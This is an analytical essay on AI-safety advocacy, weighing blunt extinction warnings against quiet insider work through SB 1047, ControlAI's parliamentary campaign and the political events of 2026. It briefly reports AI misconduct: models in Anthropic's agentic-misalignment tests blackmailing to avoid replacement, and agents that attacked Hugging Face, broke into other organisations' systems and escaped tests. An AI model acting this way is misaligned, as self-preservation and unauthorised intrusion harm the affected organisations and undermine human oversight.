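Segerie accepts much of this and admits he undervalued research in one respect. He used to think the field had enough demonstrations that AI could be dangerous. Then Anthropic published its work on "agentic misalignment", in which AI models in simulated companies used blackmail to avoid being replaced, and he now uses it in all his presentations to policymakers. If he had persuaded the field to move its money from research to advocacy a few years earlier, he might not have had his best evidence.

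Segerie expects the balance to shift further towards advocacy as AI takes over more of the research, because people will still have to persuade one another. The researcher who regretted signing the 2023 letter also expected AI to do alignment research, but saw that as a reason not to demand a pause until AI is able to do it. Waiting makes sense only if governments can then act quickly, and Segerie doubts they will, based on his experience of ministers' offices.

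## Do blunt warnings work better than moderate requests?

Before Soares asked researchers at AI companies to speak plainly, he asked the same of people who work in policy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from June 2025, he complained that many people who understand the danger, especially in Washington, raise whatever concern they expect to sound reasonable and keep quiet about superintelligence. He argued that such messages are useless at best, because they don't direct attention to the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners sense that the speaker is holding something back. A politician who is asked only for annual paperwork may conclude that the danger is small or suspect another motive, because someone who believed AI was about to kill everyone would ask for more. Soares thought softened messages had probably done harm already.

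He uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. A courageous speaker plainly names what he or she believes is the main problem, and can do so politely. For example, the speaker can tell a senator that the two of them don't have to agree and can work together wherever their interests overlap.

In the comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that speakers pass his test if they tell someone they believe AI "is your most likely cause of death". Speakers who think superintelligence is the pressing danger fail it if they remark that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Someone who worries mainly about bioweapons could make the same remark candidly, so an outsider cannot tell from a transcript who has been cowardly. This makes it hard to check how common the problem is.

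Soares suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that it would be badly received. He adds that people who mention extinction while signalling that they find the idea shameful and weird have not given plain speech a fair trial. That is plausible, since listeners pick up on embarrassment, but it also makes his theory hard to disprove, because he can blame any hostile reception on the delivery.

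### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Some of the people who helped draft it were his friends, and he had advised them to say much more explicitly that AI threatens human extinction and that only regulation with real force could avert this. By his account, the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth," which the legislature soon removed, leaving more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports.

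One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice was completely wrong. The drafter thought the bill had been only slightly too controversial, and that a slightly weaker one might have become law.

Soares drew the opposite lesson from politicians' objections to regulation. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that it would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, now vice president, had said it would entrench existing technology companies and keep out new ones. Neither objection was about extinction. Soares concluded that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry, probably meant to benefit the biggest firms, because it didn't state its purpose.

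The veto fits both views. The drafter's claim is about a milder bill and Soares's is about a blunter one, but Newsom vetoed a bill somewhere in between. The drafter can say that it asked for a little too much, and Soares can say that it gave nobody a good reason to accept any burden. Soares acknowledged that the evidence did not favor either view. Both claims could be true, since a weaker bill might have passed, while a blunter one might have failed but taught politicians more.

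Part of the disagreement is about what a bill is for. A commenter asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors who lobbied against the weak one surely would not have. Soares answered that he had no firm view on whether a blunter bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, and would matter much more if it did pass, though he warned that this memory could be hindsight. He also thought the actual bill, SB 1047, had spread the false idea that annual reports could deal with the problem fairly well. The commenter still believed that the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

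Newsom did sign a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The bill, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its signing supports the drafter's belief that a weaker bill could become law, but doesn't address Soares's doubt that laws of this kind do much to reduce the risk of extinction.

Soares and his friends have also read other evidence in opposite ways. In 2025, an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was intent on a race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem. By September 2026, Vance was telling AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to *Superintelligent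 AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI. That looks like progress for Soares's side, but it came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack may have influenced Vance more than any warnings did.

The drafter has moved a little towards Soares's view. As endorsements for MIRI's book came in, the drafter told Soares that they were "slightly breaking" the drafter's picture of what people in Washington could say. The drafter was still unsure, though, that SB 1047 should have been bolder. The endorsements show that candour worked in 2025, but the bill's drafters would have had to try it in 2023, when it might not have worked.

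Soares included this caveat in a footnote, and a commenter supported it by arguing that the Overton window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. He also thought blunt people had helped move the window by bringing arguments and demonstrations to members of Congress. But even his earliest meetings came after ChatGPT's release, so his reception there doesn't show how much of the shift was due to more capable AI.

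### Replies to Soares

Buck Shlegeris, whom Soares identifies as the commenter, agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for an idiot, and may not feel free to ask "actually, why do you think that?" Shlegeris tries to signal that some of his claims, such as that AI is a huge deal, are easier to accept than others, such as that an AI might want to take people's resources.

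He was responding to a line that Soares has since changed. The earlier version, as readers quote it in the LessWrong comments, recommended sharing concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". The current one recommends remembering how straightforward, sensible and widely supported the key points are. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe, and said he did not want anyone to pretend that something was obvious. He objects to speakers who, when asked how bad things look, get lost in whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent, when either figure means that the race is reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this happens much.

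Another reader, who is unnamed, strongly endorsed the advice about shame despite disagreeing with Soares on many subjects and not believing that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Someone with a lower estimate of the risk can say just as plainly, without accepting MIRI's conclusions, that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. The same reader added that the advice is about how to share concerns and does not settle whether to share them. A warm reception from senators would not, for example, restore the influence that Neel Nanda feared losing inside Google DeepMind.

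Being candid about a danger is also different from being candid about a remedy. One commenter would not say that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what kind of stop they wanted. They argued that, at a risk of about 25 per cent, a coalition for stopping could make things worse in many ways. They compared the slogan to that of leftists in Iran who confidently said the Shah's regime should end. The commenter thought the leftists were right in a sense, but that so much depended on how the regime ended that the slogan was a poor guide. Someone replied that people with such doubts often tell outsiders only that stopping is naive, and leave out that they would want to stop if it could be done well. The first commenter admitted sometimes making this mistake, and now tries to say more often that they wish people would not build superintelligence at all.

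Several readers worried about a different softened message, the argument that even a tiny risk deserves attention when the stakes are so high. People hear such arguments constantly, including from conspiracy theorists, and have learned to ignore them. Soares lists this one as a failure when the speaker actually thinks the risk is substantial. Saying so plainly is probably more persuasive as well as more honest.

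Geoffrey Miller wanted to go much further and call the people who build such AI evil. He argued that the public will not believe a warning from people who refuse to condemn those responsible. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, answered that the thread's comparisons with Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Soares, who was moderating the discussion, accepted that someone who privately thinks the work is evil and avoids saying so might be failing his test, but he wanted to keep the thread away from whether particular employees are evil. Soares's own argument does not require insulting developers, and Barak's reaction suggests that insults would lose the movement contacts it needs.

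### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI has come closest to testing Soares's approach in practice. Its staff write to legislators who have never heard of them, ask for a meeting, and explain the risk of extinction "without mincing words", as Miotti puts it in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

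The best figures are for Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 125 parliamentarians who had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI got these signatures from more than 160 meetings, or at most 78 per 100 meetings. That is a high rate for a small group with an alarming message, but politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more interested than those who ignore the email. The Westminster signatories are also still well under a tenth of its members.

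Pressure from voters explains few of the signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent lawmakers over 10,000 emails, but according to the same analysis, these produced only five to ten signatures. Most of the rest seem to have come from the briefings.

The politicians heard a blunt explanation but signed a milder statement. The *Campaign Statement* on ControlAI's website warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A politician can sign that without supporting a ban. The 125 signatures are therefore evidence that a blunt explanation does not frighten politicians away from a moderate request, but they give little indication of how many would support a drastic one.

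ControlAI and its allies have since asked for more, and the figures below give a rough idea of how support changes with the request.

| Request | Date | Support in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | By May 2026 | 125 parliamentarians, including 93 at Westminster |
| Emergency power to shut down data centres | 2026 | More than 10 MPs |
| Ban on superintelligence | September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers |

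These rows are not directly comparable, because ControlAI spent well over a year collecting signatures for its statement, while the amendment on data centres, which ControlAI advised on, was a detailed change to a particular law. Still, the last row is impressive. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the 70 asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. If candour worked only for mild requests, support should have fallen sharply once the request became a ban.

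ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the bill counts a system as artificial superintelligence if it could seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The bill would ban such systems, let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build them, and commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

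Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it instead of the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time. The government says a ban is not the right approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it has also rejected an emergency "kill switch", which is close to MIRI's off-switch. So far, ControlAI has persuaded many members of Parliament but not the ministers who decide.

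ControlAI also can't take all the credit for the interest in a ban. Sobel introduced his bill in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the same week that Jacob Coxon's resignation became news. But the 125 signatures came before that summer, as did *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, in which Hunt, a Labour peer, publicly called for a moratorium in February. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that by late July another peer, Luciana Berger, was leading a push through ControlAI for the government to formally recognise AI as a security threat. The incidents probably sped up a campaign that was already working.

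### What an experiment could add

ControlAI's results have no comparison group of similar politicians briefed in softer language, so a gentler campaign with as many meetings might have won just as many signatures. No one seems to have published an experiment testing blunt and softened versions of the same warning on legislators, and MIRI's own message testing in 2024 was inconclusive.

Opinion polls don't settle the question, because they measure what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, and Soares's claim is about what happens afterwards. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. A commenter under Soares's post cited a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12 per cent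 disagreed. Both results can be right, because a person can agree with a statement when a pollster reads it out and still worry far more about losing a job.

ControlAI already emails politicians who do not know it, so it could randomly choose which of them receive a blunt email and which a mild one, then count the meetings each version produces. Suppose 45 of 300 politicians agree to meet after the blunt email and 30 of 300 after the mild one. Even if the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 16, so the result would only be suggestive. A legislature is too small for much larger samples, so ControlAI would probably have to combine several countries to get a clear answer. Even then, the test would not show whether blunt emails make politicians more likely to vote for a law.

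### What quieter work has achieved

People who worked quietly inside institutions have got far more out of governments than those who issued blunt warnings. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement* credits this "inside game" with several results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some transparency from AI developers. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, which recruited researchers from the leading companies to test their models, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 required transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Inside the companies, safety researchers obtained computing power for alignment work.

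No blunt campaign has a comparable list, though blunt campaigns are much younger. The article does not show how much of this would have happened without the insiders, and it describes the gains as fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU began weakening and delaying parts of its Act. The British institute has lasted better and was still publishing research on how models cheat in tests in 2026. Perhaps an institution with its own staff is harder to abolish than an executive order, which a new president can cancel alone.

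The fragility of Biden's order matters for Soares's argument because it suggests that quiet agreements lack public support. Few voters knew about the order, so few objected when it was revoked. The industry has also become much better at politics. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. A researcher with good contacts in one administration can do little to counter that spending.

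On the other hand, a measure that does not last can still be worth having, and none of these results required officials to believe that AI could cause human extinction. Most of the measures are the kind of modest request that Soares considers useless. He could rightly reply that transparency rules would not stop superintelligence, but a government that wanted to enforce a halt would need people who can test AI systems, and Britain's institute employs them.

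Quiet and blunt groups may also help each other. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, points to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group judged that it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Rogers warns that protests can also make a whole movement look tainted, particularly if people turn to violence.

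AI safety had its own example in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk was arrested over a petrol bomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. Soares's advice is about what people should say to officials and doesn't endorse violence, but campaigners who tell millions of people they are about to die cannot control who hears the warning.

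### Should AI safety join other campaigns?

A related argument in 2026 was about which subjects to raise. Many more people are angry about jobs, children's use of chatbots and new data centres than about superintelligence. A protest outside Anthropic's offices that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, whereas an NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI more negatively, on net, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

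Alex McCoy, who works on building support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety can match the industry's money only by taking up other concerns, such as jobs, surveillance and children. He says it will stay weaker than the companies until it allies with groups that can lend it their power. He calls these concerns "symptoms" of the same disease, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power. He also argues that Congress will pass something on AI in any case, and that the groups that take part will shape it.

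John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". Blunt language has backfired on him before. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the companies down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

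The writer Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He expects a broad campaign to drop existential risk once bargaining starts, because measures that win popular support, such as a moratorium on data centres, may do little to prevent extinction. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, made a similar point about facts, saying that people in AI safety and opponents of data centres cannot even agree on how much the centres' water use matters.

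One former PauseAI staff member tried to recruit people through issues such as jobs and copyright, but gave up. They had assumed that people who joined over these issues would later come to worry about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animal welfare. The organisers of a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", with about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns on copyright also attracted little attention. The former staff member now thinks that everything PauseAI does should lead with the risk of extinction.

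This is better evidence than either side's predictions, but it is one organisation's experience and tests only part of McCoy's proposal. PauseAI asked artists to take up its cause, whereas McCoy wants AI safety groups to support the artists' cause first, which takes more effort and may gain them more in return.

People on both sides worry most about partisanship. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, said that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that AI safety must avoid this "at all costs". Anger at billionaires is more typical of the left, and some of the movement's most prominent new allies are also on the left. Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. By September, he and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent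 AI*). If Republicans come to see the ban as Sanders's project, it could lose more votes in Congress than the extra supporters bring.

That outcome is not inevitable. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition. De Simone's group tries to stay broad by welcoming people with any worry about AI, provided they support a pause. Leicht fears that extinction will drop out of the final bill, which is less likely when members share one demand than when a coalition adds a new demand for every new member. But requiring everyone to support a pause may also attract fewer people, because a parent who wants safer chatbots has to be willing to march for a pause instead.

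## Would earlier public advocacy have helped?

In mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT got the public talking about AI, a first-time poster on LessWrong asked why people in AI safety had no plans ready. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* lists work they could have started 10 or 15 years earlier: media training, explanations for every level of education, answers to foreseeable headlines, and paid advocates with contacts in Washington. The poster did not think anyone should have campaigned before the public was interested, and agreed that alignment researchers should not have given up their research.

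The question is therefore mostly about quiet preparation, and many of the reasons people gave before 2023 for staying out of politics do not apply to that. Companies have nothing to lobby against if nobody has introduced the draft law, and a spokesperson who has not yet spoken publicly cannot turn AI safety into one party's cause. Open campaigning carries both risks, so whether it would have helped is a separate question.

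Open Philanthropy could have afforded quiet preparation. Suppose that in 2016 it had hired five people from outside research to draft bills, get to know congressional staff and train speakers until the end of 2022. CAIP spent about $150,000 a month on ten people in 2025. At half that rate, seven years would have cost about $6.3 million, not much more than the $5.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's research centre in one grant. Somebody would still have had to find and manage the team.

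Open campaigning would have required MIRI to continue its outreach in 2013, and MIRI and FHI to ask the White House for binding controls in 2016 and say plainly that they feared human extinction. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom would have had less time for research that few others could do. They might also have lost goodwill among AI researchers, most of whom were sceptical about superintelligence.

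### Was anybody free to do it?

In the main reply on LessWrong, a commenter argued that the community was tiny and its suitable people were already doing useful work. Rob Miles had been explaining AI safety on YouTube since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had been writing for the news site *Vox* since 2018. Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI and then founded CSET. The commenter asked whether any of them could have done better, and whether it would have been wise to add computer scientists "with no particular talent at talking to people".

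A commenter who had worked at FHI wrote that in about 2019, people there noticed growing hostility between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased algorithms. They had practical ideas for reducing it, such as visiting each other's conferences, but no one had time to carry them out. A project to test public messages about existential risk also made no progress. The commenter wrote that FHI had dozens of subjects that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. Senior staff were busy with work such as *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The commenter still thinks that was a better use of their time, because people at the United Nations read the book.

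This is a good defence of the people who were there, but it does not explain why funders did not hire others. One person can achieve a lot. Samuel Buteau, who posts on LessWrong as Ishual, reviewed his work in Canada for ControlAI in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). Since July 2025 he had briefed more than 135 members of the Canadian Parliament, nearly a third of the total, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. But he had previously been a senior safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group, so the field did give up a researcher's time for this. ChatGPT had also been public for more than two years when he began, and politicians in 2016 might have been much less interested.

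The first commenter also objected that nobody knew in advance what to ask for or which arguments to answer, so any plan would have become outdated every couple of years. If half of a team's work became useless every two years, to take an invented rate, only about 9 per cent of its work from spring 2016 would still be useful by spring 2023, compared with half of its work from spring 2021. On these numbers, starting 15 years early would have added almost nothing, and the field's real mistake was failing to start in 2020 or 2021, after GPT-3. Trained people and personal contacts stay useful for longer than draft laws, although elections also remove contacts from office.

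Some people ignored public opinion because they were wrong about how AI would arrive, not because they were cautious about politics. Several commenters recalled that, in the early days, people expected a brilliant programmer or small team to build AGI out of public view and lose control of it soon afterwards. If that had been right, there would have been no period to prepare for in which the public used impressive but not yet catastrophic AI.

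Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, did foresee the interest. In 2022 he did much less technical work and started writing for wider audiences, partly because well-connected people at a rich person's party had seemed increasingly anxious about AI. The following May, his organisation published its one-sentence statement on extinction. He did not claim that his preparation produced the statement, but the timing is a hint that one or two years of preparation can be enough.

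Hendrycks's experience also shows that there were obstacles besides lack of time. His organisation ran a competition for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk. Someone involved wrote that the competition was very controversial on LessWrong because people thought it was too much like political advocacy, and that the controversy discouraged others from trying such work. The organiser of AI Safety Info, a website of introductory answers written by volunteers, said the field's thinkers had "very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach.

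### What restraint cost, and what it saved

Some people who defended the community's record still wished they had been better prepared. One of them, evidently the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, had expected AI safety to become a mainstream subject and had chosen to privately advise decision makers at an AI company. He thought this had gone well. But he had assumed the field's demands would grow gradually as more people were convinced. If he had foreseen how suddenly opinion would change, he would have wanted "huge asks" ready. Green-Lowe likewise thought the field had wasted its opportunity in spring 2023.

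The shortage of advocates lasted much longer than that. In the summer of 2026, Leicht's *The Flood* still counted only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies went public, and feared that these few groups could not spend such large donations well.

People's reluctance to voice their fears about AI publicly is harder to attribute to the field's early restraint. Jacob Coxon wrote in his September 2026 resignation posts, quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Soares had complained of the same habit in Washington. But employees have their own reasons to be careful, including fear of losing their jobs, and might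 have been just as guarded if MIRI had campaigned since 2013.

Political restraint had real benefits, but they are hard to measure. Someone who had worked in Washington for about a year and a half wrote in the LessWrong thread that perhaps a hundred people in the city worked on AI policy because they were concerned about AI's risks, most of them since before 2022. The commenter said they had ordinary jobs in government and think tanks and usually put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 per cent. The commenter counted restrictions on China's access to advanced chips among their successes. Some of these people might have found it harder to get such jobs if they had been known for campaigning about extinction risk.

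One commenter rejected the whole premise, arguing that the warnings of 2023 got a sympathetic hearing because of 20 years of earlier work. In this commenter's view, only someone who shares Yudkowsky's belief that survival depends on a strict international treaty could call the result an utter failure. Much of the disagreement reflects different goals. Restraint may have been reasonable for people who wanted safety research and a respectful hearing, but people who wanted a halt needed proposals and political support that hardly existed.

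An earlier campaign could also have taken money that later damaged its reputation. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had funded work on AI risk, collapsed in November 2022. One commenter thought the collapse had seriously damaged the credibility of the field's most influential people with journalists and officials. A campaign that grew quickly in 2021 and 2022 would probably have taken FTX money, and opponents would have brought it up whenever the campaign called for legislation.

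Earlier advocacy would have displaced research, but that loss looks smaller now than it would have in 2017, because MIRI has since judged that its main programme had "largely failed". Other groups' research has been more useful to advocates, as Segerie found with the blackmail experiments. The case for having moved people into advocacy is therefore stronger for MIRI than for the field as a whole.

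### From Hugging Face to the midterm elections

The second half of 2026 is a rare chance to see what makes politicians pay attention. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

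Also in July, leading figures at the AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* names Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories asked for something like MIRI's off-switch. They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to buy time for safeguards and oversight, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

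Coxon resigned on 8 September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In Congress the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, who had warned that regulation would help China, called the subject "scary stuff".

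On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to keep members in Washington until they had passed safeguards. He refused, saying that hasty regulation would lose the race to China, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a copy of a CNBC report.

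Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the bill would bar companies from training any system using more than about 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

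President Trump had taken the opposite position at the United Nations the day before Sanders's announcement. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He apparently did not know that the word has a particular meaning in AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which was the administration's main response to the warnings.

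### Did the incidents or the advocates get Congress's attention?

If politicians acted because of the incidents, they should have cited the incidents as their reason, and those who had never met an advocate should have acted as readily as those who had. If they acted because of earlier advocacy, the politicians whom advocates had reached should have acted sooner or gone further, and their proposals should resemble the advocates'.

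Much of the evidence supports the first explanation. Sanders's office cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify his bill. Ten House members from both parties also cited escaped agents in asking their leaders to hurry, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

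The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the importance voters attach to AI grew as much in one week of September as in the previous year. That year included the publicity for MIRI's book, but also the attack on Hugging Face. Even after the increase, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime.

The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly, because the attack became public in July and the rush in Congress came in September. Congress's usual August break accounts for some of the delay. But the rush began the day after Coxon spoke plainly, and no new failure of an AI system prompted it. He did what Bagiński and Buteau had asked of company employees a year earlier, so his resignation was a kind of advocacy. It worked partly because the attack had made his warning easier to believe. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon thought that warning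 shots like the attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down.

 

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times, called this "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". This is literally wrong, since researchers spoke at the Senate forum in 2023. But if it describes how most members felt, earlier advocacy had not reached them, and Coxon's position inside a leading company gave him an authority that outside campaigners lacked.

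The best evidence that advocacy helped is that the lawmakers who went furthest, Casar and Sanders, had earlier contact with MIRI's arguments. According to thezvi, MIRI's book had persuaded Casar of the danger before the attack, and Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February. Many of the lawmakers who joined in that September asked for weaker measures than a ban, such as tests or emergency "kill switches". In Britain, ControlAI had also won many supporters in Parliament before the summer. Politicians who already distrust technology companies are more likely to read such a book or accept such a meeting, so advocacy may only partly explain their positions. Still, although the incidents seem to explain when Congress paid attention, advocacy helps explain why a few members had a drastic proposal to make.

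All of this advocacy was recent. Advocates could have briefed Sanders as a senator in 2016, but Casar only entered Congress in 2023. The events of 2026 therefore support preparing a year or two before a crisis much more than starting a decade earlier.

Public opinion changed less than politicians' behaviour. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could easily be due to chance. Many people already disliked AI, and the events of September mainly made politicians act on that dislike.

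### Has the warning about crying wolf come true?

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, worried that that spring's publicity had been "too successful too soon". He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, he wrote, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly". Politicians who had risked their reputations would be embarrassed just as the real danger was approaching and their support mattered most.

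He accepted that the publicity might prove necessary, and did not say it was wrong. He wanted advocates to say clearly that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive, to avoid celebrating, and to work with AI ethics researchers on shared aims such as outside testing of AI systems. One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the warnings foolish after only a decade. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader thought that useful, well-behaved AI would make the public complacent until it was too late.

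So far events have supported the first reader. The incidents came two years before the date Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined, and they made the warnings of 2023 look more reasonable. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

There has been some backlash, but most of it does not depend on anyone having made a failed prediction. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the companies' heavy spending might be the real reason for wanting a slowdown.

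Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against the campaign that MIRI could have started in 2013. MIRI's staff would have had to hold the public's attention for almost ten years before ordinary people could talk to a capable AI, and opponents could have pointed to every uneventful year. The same problem may return, because Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". If that hasn't happened by 2031, many people will remember it as a failed prediction, even though Coxon wrote only "could".

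### Republican votes and the next crisis

People who defend restraint often say that it kept AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. Polls from autumn 2026 offer mixed evidence for this. The figures below come from a Politico survey reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and a survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post* reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

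| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | Blaze Media |
| AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | Blaze Media |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on most of these measures, but many Republicans are worried too. The Politico survey grouped people by their 2024 vote. The gap may owe more to Trump's opposition than to anything advocates did, so an earlier campaign would not necessarily have created it. The polls cannot show whether such a campaign would have widened it.

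The gap matters because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but Trump can still veto their bills. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

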